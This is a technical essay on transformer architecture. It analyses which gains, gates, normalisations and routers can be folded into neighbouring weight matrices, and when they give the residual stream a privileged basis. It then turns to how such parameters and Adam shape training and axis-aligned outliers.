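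Where LayerScale multiplies the branch, Yu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, multiply the skip path:

x_new = r ⊙ x + F(N(x))

The entries of the learned vector r start at 1. Yu and colleagues used this technique, called ResScale, in their image models because it did better in their tests than LayerScale or scaling both paths.

The skip path has no matrix of its own, so r has nothing next to it that could absorb it. In a network without normalisation, though, we can carry it through all the layers to the end. Take two layers,

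x₁ = r₁ ⊙ x₀ + F₁(x₀) and x₂ = r₂ ⊙ x₁ + F₂(x₁)

and measure the stream in new units, z₁ = x₁/r₁ and z₂ = x₂/(r₁ ⊙ r₂), dividing entry by entry. Then

z₁ = x₀ + F₁(x₀)/r₁
z₂ = z₁ + F₂(r₁ ⊙ z₁)/(r₁ ⊙ r₂)

and both multipliers are gone from the skip path. Each layer's output matrix and output bias absorb the division, and its reading matrices absorb the multiplication. We continue in this way until the last matrix absorbs the product of all the r's. The only requirement is that no entry of r is zero. In such a network, ResScale therefore doesn't single out axes, even though a search of the immediate neighbourhood would have found no place to fold it.

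This procedure fails with RMSNorm. The second layer now needs N(r₁ ⊙ z₁) as its input, and no matrix can recover that from N(z₁), because multiplying by r₁ changes the divisor by a factor that depends on z₁. With r₁ = (2, 1), the divisor becomes 1.98 times as large for z₁ = (7, 1) but only 1.03 times as large for z₁ = (1, 7).

Rotations don't help either. If we rotate the stream by Q₀ before the multiplier and by Q₁ after it, the skip path has to apply Q₁ diag(r) Q₀ᵀ, which must be diagonal. By the same reasoning as for the ellipsoid, Q₀ and Q₁ must both be signed permutations if the entries of r differ in size.

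This problem doesn't arise if r is a single positive number c. Then N(cz) = N(z), apart from the effect of ε, so the reading matrices don't need to change. We only need to divide the output matrices by the accumulated product of the scalars.

We can keep the rescaled stream if we also change the normalisation. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a scheme for training and running a model jointly without assembling its full weights. The scheme repeatedly changes the stream's coordinates by a matrix T, which need not be a rotation. After folding the gains into the next matrices, it gives each normalisation a second matrix that undoes T before the vector's length is measured. For ResScale, that second matrix would be diagonal, and the layer would receive z₁ but divide by the length of r₁ ⊙ z₁.

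The same device works for Gemma's branch outputs. We could fold g into W if the normalisation divided by the root mean square of Wh, not of g ⊙ Wh. In the first example, dividing (14, 1) by 5 gives the correct (2.8, 0.2). In both cases, the uneven multiplier moves into the calculation of length, where it still distinguishes the axes.

### A final gain before a tied unembedding

At the end of a language model, a last normalisation and its gain come before the unembedding matrix E:

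scores = E(g ⊙ N(x))

Ordinarily we would replace E with E diag(g). But many models are tied, meaning they also use E for the embeddings at the start, where row v is the vector that enters the stream for token v. Changing E would then change the model's input as well. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma4_provider*, a configuration for Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts models, ties these weights.

If we make a separate copy of E for the unembedding, we can fold the gain into that copy exactly. With 100,000 tokens and 2,000 coordinates, the copy adds 200 million numbers to memory. OpenMachine writes that Gemma's final gain cannot be folded, which is true as long as the embedding and unembedding matrices stay tied. Qwen3-8B stores these two matrices separately, and the developers folded its final gain.

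Suppose we leave the matrices tied and rotate the stream by Q. Every embedding rotates, so E becomes EQᵀ, and the scores become

EQᵀG′Q N(x)

If the columns of E are linearly independent, these scores match the original ones for every x only if G′ = QGQᵀ. QGQᵀ must therefore be diagonal, so coordinates with different gains can't mix. The signs of the gains also matter here. On a branch output, a gain of −2 could become 2 because W absorbed the minus sign, but a tied E can't absorb it without changing the embedding. Coordinates with gains of 2 and −2 therefore can't mix here.

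Tied matrices and uneven gains single out a basis only in combination. If the matrices are tied but all the gains are equal, the two rotations cancel and the scores stay the same. If the gains are uneven but the matrices are separate, the gain folds into the neighbouring matrix. This is why the criterion for folding requires the neighbouring matrix to be free to absorb the gain, as well as to exist.

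### Replacing the normalisation with a constant

Another way to remove a branch-output gain is to change the function slightly. Huawei's Pangu Team (2025) did this in *Pangu Light* for the Pangu language models, which normalise their branch outputs as Gemma does. Removing these normalisations from a model with 38 billion parameters makes it up to 6% faster on Huawei's chips.

The team ran the trained model on sample text and computed the average of 1/RMS over the vectors entering each of these normalisations. They then replaced the division with multiplication by that average, s. What is left of the operation is

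s·g ⊙ Wh

which is linear for fixed parameters and has a free matrix in front of it. Multiplying the i-th row of W by s·gᵢ removes it completely.

The second step is as exact as folding LayerScale, so all the approximation is in the first step. Suppose half the vectors have a root mean square of 1 and half have 4. The average of 1/RMS is 0.625, so the first half come out at 62.5% of their correct length and the second half at 250%. The method depends on the root mean square varying little from one vector to the next, and the team report that it stabilises towards the end of training.

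A model with 14 billion parameters averaged 59.9 over six benchmarks. After the replacement and fine-tuning on about 9 billion tokens, it averaged 59.0. Deleting the normalisations without putting a constant in their place reduced the average to 51.2. Because fine-tuning let the model adapt, the 0.9-point loss doesn't measure the error of the replacement alone.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a method that starts earlier, during training. It gradually replaces normalisations with learned linear or affine maps that don't depend on the input. The network adapts to losing the division as it trains, and the maps that remain can be folded exactly.

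In Pangu, the constant also removes the constraint on the axes. Without the division, branch outputs no longer lie on an ellipsoid, and the gain can be folded into W. Rotating the stream then only requires rotating the output matrix.

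## Gates, elementwise nonlinearities and routing

After training, the gains in the previous sections are the same for every input. A gate also multiplies each coordinate by a number, but the network computes that number from the input, typically by applying a matrix and then a sigmoid.

No matrix can do the same job for all inputs. Suppose one coordinate of a gated layer is

sigmoid(w · x) × (v · x)

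where w and v are learned vectors, and take an input x for which both dot products are 1. The coordinate equals sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. Doubling x would double the output of any matrix, to 1.46. The gated layer gives 2 × sigmoid(2), or about 1.76, because the gate has risen from 0.73 to 0.88.

A multiplier is a gate only if it varies with the input, whatever its formula. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained language models with many kinds of gate in their attention layers. In one variant, each multiplier was the sigmoid of a learned number that didn't depend on the input. This multiplier is constant after training, so the next matrix can absorb it, and it adds no nonlinearity to the finished layer. The variant lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.917. They suggest that added nonlinearity was probably responsible, but the improvement must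 come from an effect on training or from chance differences between runs.

### The product of two vectors

Many gated layers multiply two vectors entry by entry. To see which changes of basis this allows, take the bare product u ⊙ v and apply an invertible matrix A to u and another, B, to v. The next layer can undo the change if some matrix C satisfies

(Au) ⊙ (Bv) = C(u ⊙ v) for all u and v.

Let u = eᵢ and v = eⱼ, with i different from j. These vectors have no non-zero coordinate in common, so their product is zero and the right side is zero too. In row k, the left side is aₖᵢbₖⱼ. Therefore

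aₖᵢbₖⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

Since A is invertible, row k of A has a non-zero entry, say in column i. Then bₖⱼ = 0 for every other column j. B is also invertible, so bₖᵢ is non-zero, and the same argument with A and B swapped shows that row k of A is zero outside column i. Every row of A therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, and the corresponding row of B has its only non-zero entry in the same column.

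Finally, let u = v = eᵢ. Then u ⊙ v = eᵢ, so the i-th column of C is (Aeᵢ) ⊙ (Beᵢ), which has one non-zero entry, in the same place as in Aeᵢ and Beᵢ. Therefore A, B and C are monomial matrices with the same permutation, and each scale factor in C is the product of the matching factors in A and B. Conversely, any three matrices of this form satisfy the equation.

For example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) have the elementwise product (0, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose product is (−0.5, 0.5). No matrix sends (0, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5). Adding a bias doesn't help, because when u is zero the products before and after rotation are both zero, so the bias would have to be zero.

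Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, note that the elementwise product does not commute with a general rotation Q, since (Qu) ⊙ (Qv) differs from Q(u ⊙ v). The proof also rules out every other kind of mixing between coordinates, even when u and v are transformed by different matrices. When u = v, the product squares each coordinate, and the result agrees with Godfrey and colleagues' calculation for x². The proof uses no activation function, so multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate is enough to single out a basis.

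### Gated MLPs

SwiGLU, the gated MLP in many current language models, computes

W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

W_down can undo a rescaling of W_up x, as with the row and column multipliers earlier, but it cannot undo a rescaling of SiLU's input. The product proof also shows that any reordering must be the same on the gate and linear sides. So we can only reorder the hidden units and rescale their linear side.

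*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the same rescaling for any invertible diagonal matrix. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) adds that a SwiGLU MLP, like a ReLU MLP, has one free scale per hidden unit.

A ReLU unit can be rescaled only by positive factors, but the linear side of a SwiGLU unit can also be rescaled by negative ones. Suppose a unit's gate input is 2 and its linear input is −3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the unit outputs −5.28. If we negate its row of W_up and its column of W_down, it outputs 5.28 and the network computes the same function. The sign of a SwiGLU unit's output is therefore a convention, although a difference in sign between two inputs is still meaningful. An analyst who looks only at the texts with the largest positive values may miss half of what the unit responds to. The sign of the gate input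 is not a convention, because negating it changes the size of SiLU's output as well as its sign.

Gated MLPs with other gate functions differ only in which scales they allow:

| Function on the gate side | Gate side | Linear side |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU (SwiGLU) or GELU (GeGLU) | reordering | same reordering, any non-zero factors |
| Sigmoid (GLU) | reordering | same reordering, any non-zero factors |
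| ReLU (ReGLU) | reordering, positive factors | same reordering, any non-zero factors |
| None (a bilinear layer) | reordering, any non-zero factors | same reordering, any non-zero factors |

In an ordinary layer, we can flip the sign of a sigmoid's input without changing what the network computes, because sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x) and the next layer can flip its weights and absorb the 1 into its bias. This doesn't work in a gate, because the linear side multiplies the sigmoid's output. The 1 becomes W_up x, which varies with the input, so no bias can absorb it.

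### Rotations that have to run on every input

People who compress language models run into this limit, as QuaRot's run-time rotation showed. In *DartQuant*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) rotate a model's activations at four places for the same purpose. They describe their inference framework as identical to that of SpinQuant, an earlier method that trains the rotations.

| Rotation | What it rotates | How the model applies it | What decides this |
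|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | the residual stream | merged into the weights | free matrices on both sides, once the gains are folded |
| R2 | the values in each attention head | merged into the value and output matrices | attention only averages whole vectors |
| R3 | queries and keys after rotary encoding | at run time | the encoding comes between the weights and the rotation |
| R4 | the hidden units of the MLP, just before W_down | at run time, with its inverse merged into W_down | SiLU and the product |

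Shao and colleagues say that R4 can't be merged into W_up or W_gate because of the gating mechanism. That is correct, but SiLU alone would prevent the merge, so an MLP with an activation function and no gate has the same problem. *ConQuR* (Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri, 2026) also merges R1 and R2 and computes R3 and R4 for every token.

The difference in computation affects which rotations these methods can use. Both methods fit the merged rotations, R1 and R2, to the model's activations, but use Hadamard matrices for R3 and R4 because these have a fast algorithm. Multiplying a vector of 8,192 coordinates by a full matrix takes about 67 million multiplications, while the fast Hadamard algorithm needs only about 106,000 additions and subtractions.

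The benefit can be large enough to justify some extra computation at run time. Plain rounding of Llama-2 7B's weights and activations to 4 bits raised its average perplexity on three text datasets from 16.88 to 668.50. With DartQuant, the average perplexity was 18.53.

### One gate per head or one per coordinate

In an ordinary attention head, the only operation between the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O is an average, so we can replace W_V with SW_V and W_O with W_O S⁻¹ for any invertible S without changing the head's output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* lists this freedom for every head, along with the freedom to reorder the heads. In grouped-query attention, which many models use, several query heads share one set of values, so they must also share S. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) makes this point for rescalings, which need one factor per group.

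Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output y by a gate before it reached W_O. They computed the gate from the current token's normalised stream vector and compared gates that use a single number per head with gates that use a separate number for every coordinate.

A single number g doesn't restrict S at all, because g(Sy) = S(gy) and the next matrix can still cancel S. With a vector of gates g, cancelling S requires a new gate g′ and a fixed matrix C such that

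g′ ⊙ (Sy) = C(g ⊙ y).

For a given gate, y can still vary, because it averages values from other tokens. The two sides must therefore agree as matrices, which means

g′ᵢsᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼgⱼ for every i and j.

If row i of S had non-zero entries in columns j and k, dividing one equation by the other would make gⱼ/gₖ a constant. But the network computes the gates of different coordinates separately, so their ratio changes with the input. Each row of S can therefore have only one non-zero entry, and S is monomial. This holds however the network computes g′, so even a more complicated gate would not allow a rotation that mixes coordinates.

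The mixture-of-experts models in the study had four sets of values per layer, each with 128 coordinates. S therefore has 4 × 128² = 65,536 continuous degrees of freedom per layer with one gate per head, but only 4 × 128 = 512 with one gate per coordinate.

Qiu and colleagues tried several other operations in the same position. The perplexities below are for 15-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens. The last column gives the result of applying the criterion to each operation.

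| What comes between the average and W_O | Perplexity | Changes of basis allowed in a head |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.026 | every invertible matrix |
| SiLU on each coordinate | 5.975 | permutations |
| Multiplier that doesn't depend on the input | 5.917 | every invertible matrix, after folding |
| Added vector, computed by a matrix | 5.882 | every invertible matrix |
| RMSNorm on each head | 5.847 | rotations, after folding its gain |
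| Added vector, computed by a matrix and SiLU | 5.821 | permutations |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | every invertible matrix |
| One gate per coordinate | 5.761 | monomial matrices |

How much an operation improves perplexity depends little on whether it singles out axes. SiLU fixes the axes and their units but improves perplexity less than anything else in the table. One gate per head singles out no axes, yet it achieves 88% of the improvement of one gate per coordinate, with 1.6 million extra parameters instead of 201 million. That proportion varies between models. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters and no experts, perplexity fell from 7.421 to 7.370 with one gate per head and to 7.288 with one per coordinate, so the per-head gate achieved only 38% of the improvement.

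*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model with one gate per attention head and points out that such a gate is equivalent to adding an extra token that takes up some of the attention and contributes nothing to the output. The remaining attention weights then sum to the gate's value g instead of one. A value bias b_V would therefore contribute g·b_V, which changes with the input, so it would no longer fold into the output bias.

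Qiu and colleagues also tested an elementwise gate after W_O, just before the branch output enters the residual stream. No matrix comes between this gate and the addition, so the ratio argument applies to the stream itself, and the gate would rule out rotating it. Adding the gate barely changed perplexity, from 6.026 to 6.017. Qiu and colleagues explain that a gate there puts no nonlinearity between W_V and W_O, which still act as a single linear map.

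### Dynamic Tanh

Some recent transformers replace their normalisation layers with an operation on each coordinate. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduces Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, for this purpose:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a single learned number, and γ and β are a gain and a bias. The matrices applied to the result can absorb γ and β, as they do for LayerNorm. But the tanh remains and acts directly on the coordinates of the residual stream.

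No matrix B can compensate for rotating the stream by 45 degrees before the tanh. If α = 1 and we ignore γ and β, the tanh maps the stream vector (2, 0) to (0.96, 0). Rotating the vector first gives (1.41, 1.41), which the tanh maps to (0.89, 0.89), so B would have to map (0.96, 0) to (0.89, 0.89). Since B is linear, it would then map (0.76, 0), the tanh of (1, 0), to (0.70, 0.70). But rotating (1, 0) first and then applying the tanh gives (0.61, 0.61).

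Because tanh acts on each coordinate separately and its slope varies, the only changes of basis that can leave the network's function unchanged are monomial matrices, which reorder and rescale coordinates. To rescale a coordinate by a, we need tanh(ax) = b·tanh(x) for every x. For large x both tanh functions approach 1 or −1, so b is 1 or −1, and so is a. We can therefore reorder the stream's coordinates and flip their signs. We can also multiply the whole stream by one positive number, if every DyT layer divides its α by that number. This gives a stream of 4,096 coordinates one continuous degree of freedom, compared with about 8.4 million for RMSNorm.

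*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) cites a 1992 result by Sussmann that reordering hidden units and flipping their signs are the only changes to those units that preserve the function of an irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer. DyT allows the same changes in the residual stream, where the same axes persist through every layer.

DyT can replace a normalisation layer without other changes to the architecture, but it complicates methods that rotate the stream. The rotation R1 in the table above merges into the weights when the model uses RMSNorm, whereas a model with DyT would have to undo R1 at run time before every tanh.

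*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm by a decoupling step that removes its rotation symmetry. In RMSNorm, all coordinates share one divisor, which rotations preserve. After decoupling, each output coordinate depends only on its own input. The paper also derives an alternative, DyISRU, which treats outliers more like normalisation does but still singles out the axes because it works on each coordinate separately.

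*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searches for better functions of this kind and proposes Derf(x) = erf(αx + s), where erf is an S-shaped function similar to tanh. It reports that Derf outperforms LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT in several fields, including image recognition and DNA modelling. If all coordinates share one non-zero s, we can't even flip the sign of a single coordinate before Derf and undo the flip afterwards, because s would also have to change sign for that coordinate.

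How much the choice of axes matters in a particular model depends on how large its values are. The tanh of 0.1 is 0.0997, so DyT is almost linear when αx is small, and a rotation causes little error there. The axes matter most for large coordinates, which the tanh compresses.

Interpretability researchers sometimes choose DyT for convenience. *SCALAR* (2025), a study of how features in small language models interact, replaces LayerNorm with DyT because an elementwise function makes the derivatives of an MLP block easier to compute. The replacement gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have once its gains are folded. Anyone applying the results to ordinary transformers should check that they don't depend on that basis.

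### Gains computed from the input

AdaLN, one of the normalisations in the *KroQuant* test, computes its gain from a second input c. In an image generator, c usually encodes the current time step and what the image should show. The layer outputs

γ(c) ⊙ N(x) + β(c)

where N is the normalisation without its usual gain and bias. For any one value of c, γ(c) is a constant vector, and we can fold it into the matrices that follow. A generator that only ever used 50 values of c could store 50 folded copies of those matrices, but no single copy would be right for all of them.

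If we rotate the stream, γ(c) multiplies the rotated vector with no matrix in between. By the ratio argument, two coordinates can mix only if their gains keep the same ratio for every c. AdaLN therefore singles out the stream's axes, unlike a fixed gain in the same position. The shift β(c) adds no further restriction, because the next matrix turns it into another added vector, which the network can compute in any basis.

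Squeeze-and-excitation, a component of some image networks, averages each channel over the whole image and passes the averages through a small network that ends in a sigmoid. It then multiplies each channel by its own output from that network. These per-channel gates single out the channels as axes.

### What a router fixes

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router gives each expert a score, and the layer sends the token to the experts with the highest scores. Routing does not privilege the basis of the residual stream, because the coordinates that the layer compares are the scores, not the entries of the stream.

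Lau and Su write the router as softmax(Wx), where W has one row per expert. If we rotate the stream, W can absorb the rotation like any matrix that reads the stream, so every token goes to the same experts with the same weights. The experts' matrices absorb it too, as in an ordinary MLP. Shao and colleagues also report results for two mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-MoE.

The rows of W are still important directions in the stream, because the difference between two rows determines which inputs score higher for one expert than for the other. But training can place these directions anywhere relative to the axes, and rotating the stream rotates them too.

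The router does fix the list of experts. Suppose two experts have scores of 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Rotating the score vector by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12), which would favour the wrong expert. We can swap the scores if we also swap the experts. As Lau and Su note, we can also add the same vector a to every row of W. That adds a · x to every score, which cancels in the softmax. Doubling the scores would keep the same winner but change the weights to 0.88 and 0.12.

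### The space an operation acts on

The router illustrates the general rule that an operation singles out a basis in the space it acts on, but not in a space upstream of a free matrix. If an operation receives x only through a free matrix, that matrix can absorb any change of basis in x, however strongly the operation depends on its own coordinates. Likewise, a free matrix after the operation can absorb any change of basis in the space downstream.

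A SwiGLU layer singles out a basis for its hidden units but not for the residual stream, because W_gate and W_up, which come before the elementwise product, and W_down, which comes after it, can absorb a change of basis in the stream. DyT, AdaLN and a gate placed after W_O do single out a basis for the stream, because they act on its coordinates with no free matrix in between.

Sweeney states the rule for transformers as part of a proof: when the stream's coordinates change, the queries, keys, values and hidden MLP activations stay the same. Sweeney also tested the rule on seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have gated MLPs. The test reordered the stream's coordinates and, in the models with RMSNorm, also flipped the signs of some coordinates. No output score changed by more than 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm subtracts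 the mean, changed the scores by as much as 105.8.

The same rule covers softmax wherever it occurs. In attention, the scores belong to token positions, so the softmax fixes the list of positions. At the end of a language model, they belong to the possible next tokens, so it fixes the vocabulary. The softmax leaves the stream's basis free in both cases because there are matrices between the stream and the scores. An operation that only picks the largest of several coordinates allows slightly more changes than a softmax. We can reorder the coordinates, add the same amount to all of them, or multiply them all by the same positive number without changing which one is largest.

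## Why a foldable parameter can still matter during training

Folding a gain into the next matrix leaves the network's function unchanged. But if training continues, the folded and original networks start to compute different functions after a single step, because gradient descent updates the parameters, and the two networks have different parameters. So a parameter that adds nothing to the functions a network can compute can still affect which function training finds and whether the trained features lie along the coordinate axes.

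### One gradient step with a gain

Suppose a layer multiplies each input coordinate j by a gain gⱼ and then applies a matrix W. The output depends on g and W only through the matrix M with entries Mᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼgⱼ. If we fold the gain into the matrix and train M directly, a step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes Mᵢⱼ by −ηGᵢⱼ, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to M.

If we store W and g separately, the chain rule gives their gradients, which Velikanov and colleagues write out for their row and column multipliers. With L for the loss, and only a column multiplier g, they are

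∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = gⱼGᵢⱼ and ∂L/∂gⱼ = Σₖ WₖⱼGₖⱼ

W and g each take a step against their own gradient. Multiplying the new values together and dropping the term in η², which is negligible for small steps, we find that the effective entry changes by

−η(gⱼ²Gᵢⱼ + Wᵢⱼ Σₖ WₖⱼGₖⱼ)

The factor gⱼ² acts as a separate learning rate for column j, so a gain of 2 quadruples that column's step. The sum over k comes from the gain's own step, which rescales the whole column.

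For example, a single row W = (1, 4) with gain g = (2, 0.5) has the effective row (2, 2). Suppose both entries of G are 1 and η is 0.01. If we store the effective row directly, it moves to (1.99, 1.99). If we store W and g separately, W moves to (0.98, 3.995) and g to (1.99, 0.46), so the effective row becomes (1.95, 1.84). Its second entry moves about three times as far as its first, even though the two started equal and had equal gradients.

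Even when every gain is 1, as at the start of training, the sum over k remains, so the step differs from the folded network's.

This difference depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the layer's input by Q, M becomes MQᵀ and G becomes GQᵀ. Gradient descent on M subtracts ηGQᵀ, which is the old step in the new axes, so training a plain matrix gives the same network whichever axes we choose. With a vector of gains, the step treats each column of M separately, and the columns of MQᵀ are mixtures of the columns of M.

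A single learned number s, used in place of the vector, also changes the path of training, but it doesn't make that path depend on the choice of axes. The effective matrix then changes by −η(s²G + cW), where c is the sum of WₖₗGₖₗ over the whole matrix, and a rotation leaves that sum unchanged.

### Adam's separate scale for every weight

Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and sets the step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradients are always small therefore moves about as far per step as one whose gradients are always large. Because Adam does this for each weight separately, its steps depend on the axes in which the network stores its weights, even if there are no gains.

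On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, so only the signs remain. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Adam steps along (1, 1), up to an overall sign. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but in the original axes that direction is (1.41, 0). Plain gradient descent steps along (3, 1) in the original axes in both cases.

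Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is plain gradient descent on a random batch of examples at each step. Adding momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps, doesn't make SGD depend on the axes, because averaging vectors and then rotating the result is the same as rotating them first and then averaging.

If we rotate the initial residual stream of a transformer whose normalisations have only scalar gains, train it with SGD and rotate back, we get the model we would have had without the rotation. Initial weights usually come from a distribution with no preferred direction, so every rotated copy of the trained model was equally likely. Adam removes this guarantee, but we can't infer from this how strongly it will favour the axes or what the result will look like.

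### LayerScale in image and language models

LayerScale multiplies a branch's output by a learned vector that folds into the matrix before it. The derivation above applies with rows in place of columns, so updating one entry of the vector moves all the weights in the folded matrix that produce the corresponding output coordinate together. Touvron and colleagues say they wanted to group the updates of weights that belong to the same output channel.

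*Going Deeper with Image Transformers* compares LayerScale with a single learned scalar per branch that starts from the same small value. The comparison uses small image transformers of different depths, trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. As a control, the paper also trains a new network with the factors that LayerScale had learned held fixed. The table gives the percentage of validation images that each network classified correctly.

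| Layers | No scaling | One scalar per branch | LayerScale | LayerScale's final factors, held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| 18 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| 24 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 81.2 |
| 36 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 81.6 |

All four versions can compute exactly the same functions, yet at 36 layers LayerScale's vector reached 82.9% and the scalar 81.6% when both started from the small value. When both started at zero, the vector reached 82.7% and the scalar again reached 81.6%. At 12 and 18 layers, the two were almost level when they started from the small value, but the vector led by 1.4 points when both started at zero.

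The control shows that having the right final factors isn't enough. It doesn't quite prove that the factors help by changing during training, because with fixed factors the branches also don't start near zero. But the scalar did start near zero and could change, and it did no better. Touvron and colleagues describe the control as slightly better than no scaling, which is true at 24 layers but not at 36. They report one accuracy per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.

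LayerScale lowered a language model's average benchmark score in a later test. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion parameters with each of 19 published architecture changes, using the same data and training settings. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, the unmodified model scored 0.4829 and the one with LayerScale 0.4738. The drop was more than four times the standard deviation between runs of the unmodified model, and it was spread fairly evenly over the benchmarks.

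Zhao and colleagues trained the LayerScale model only once and did not repeat it at 3 billion parameters. They estimated the variation between runs from three runs, so their significance level of 0.00018 is too low. But two other configurations they also ran three times varied even less, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

They call the cause unresolved, but suggest that branches starting so close to zero may train too slowly under a recipe designed for ordinary branches. However, the factors themselves may not have stayed small for long. At the learning rates they used, Adam could have moved a factor by about 0.3 in the first 2,000 steps if its gradient had kept the same sign. Zhao and colleagues started the factors at 0.0001 and state that this matches the original work, but Touvron and colleagues used 0.00001 for networks of the same depth, 24 layers.

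The two results are compatible because the deep image transformers were harder to train than the language model. At 24 and 36 layers, the unscaled image network failed before the end of training until Touvron and colleagues adjusted another setting. The language model trained without trouble, so it had less to gain from a gentler start. In both cases, a vector that we could fold away after training changed how good the finished model was.

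### Learnable multipliers

Velikanov and colleagues train row and column multipliers that also merge into their matrices after training. They argue that the data should determine the scale of a weight matrix, but that without multipliers the training settings determine it. Gradient noise makes the matrix grow, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the matrix settles at a size proportional to the square root of the ratio of the learning rate to the decay rate.

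A multiplier can escape this balance. Its gradient sums contributions from a whole row or column, as in the sum over k above, which averages out much of the noise, so the multiplier can do without strong weight decay. An experiment tested this by varying the size at which a language model's final matrix settles. The loss got clearly worse at extreme sizes when the preceding gain was frozen at 1, but stayed stable when the gain was a learned scalar or vector, because the gain compensated.

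Velikanov and colleagues then trained a model with about 0.5 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. With Adam, multipliers raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 30.80% to 32.01%. With Muon, an optimiser that processes the update to each matrix as a whole instead of dividing it entry by entry, the average rose from 31.88% to 32.98%. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on Adam's entry-by-entry scaling. In the layers they measured, the rows of the finished matrices also varied much more in length when the model had trained with multipliers.

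Multipliers that are redundant even with one another also had an effect. In attention, doubling a multiplier on the queries and halving one on the keys leaves the output unchanged, so the loss does not constrain their ratio. The ratio drifted during training, and such drifts eventually produced huge activations and numerical failure. Removing the redundant multipliers fixed this but, to the researchers' surprise, made the final model worse, so they kept the multipliers and applied a small weight decay instead.

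Extra multipliers don't always help. Adding row multipliers to the final matrix, one for each possible next token, reduced performance. Velikanov and colleagues suggest that these multipliers could let the model quickly fit each token's overall frequency without improving its internal features.

### Outliers along the axes of the residual stream

These experiments measured how well models perform. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied how training affects the axes. They started from Tim Dettmers's finding that certain residual coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. The rotation symmetry of the residual stream gives no reason to expect this. A large feature pointing in a random direction would spread over all d coordinates, each receiving about 1/√d of its length, which is less than 3% for a stream of 1,280 coordinates.

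Elhage and colleagues looked for the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran the model on about 131,000 tokens and counted any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the coordinates produced outliers, and the outliers grew through the layers.

To avoid relying on an arbitrary threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which shows how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates xᵢ of one activation vector, with mean μ, it is

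kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (mean of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and the remaining one equals 20, the kurtosis rises to about 74.

Elhage and colleagues expect a kurtosis of 3 when features have no relation to the axes. We can draw a random direction by sampling every coordinate independently from a normal distribution and then rescaling the vector. An activation vector is a sum of features, so if each feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of the sum are also normally distributed, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis for each token and averaged over many tokens. The average was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

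A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the activations are aligned with the axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule alignment out, because features that lie along the axes could themselves have normally distributed strengths.

#### Ruling out the architecture and rounding

LayerNorm was the first suspected cause of the outliers, since it subtracts the mean and has a gain for every coordinate. Elhage and colleagues trained a model without the subtraction and with a single scalar gain. It performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed. The outliers therefore did not require per-coordinate gains.

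Another theory blamed rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in coordinates of their own. But rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, as described earlier, so the finished model didn't need those axes. To test whether training needed them, the researchers inserted fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, and trained two new models:

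- With a shared rotation, every layer used the same random matrix, so all the layers stored their weights in one set of axes and the stream used another.
- With independent rotations, each read and each write had its own random matrix, so no two layers had axes in common.

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, so training probably doesn't rely on the usual axes for precision. The kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both. But in the model with a shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared when the researchers converted the stream's values to the axes in which the layers stored their weights. In the model with independent rotations, the same conversion showed only small tails, mostly in the early layers.

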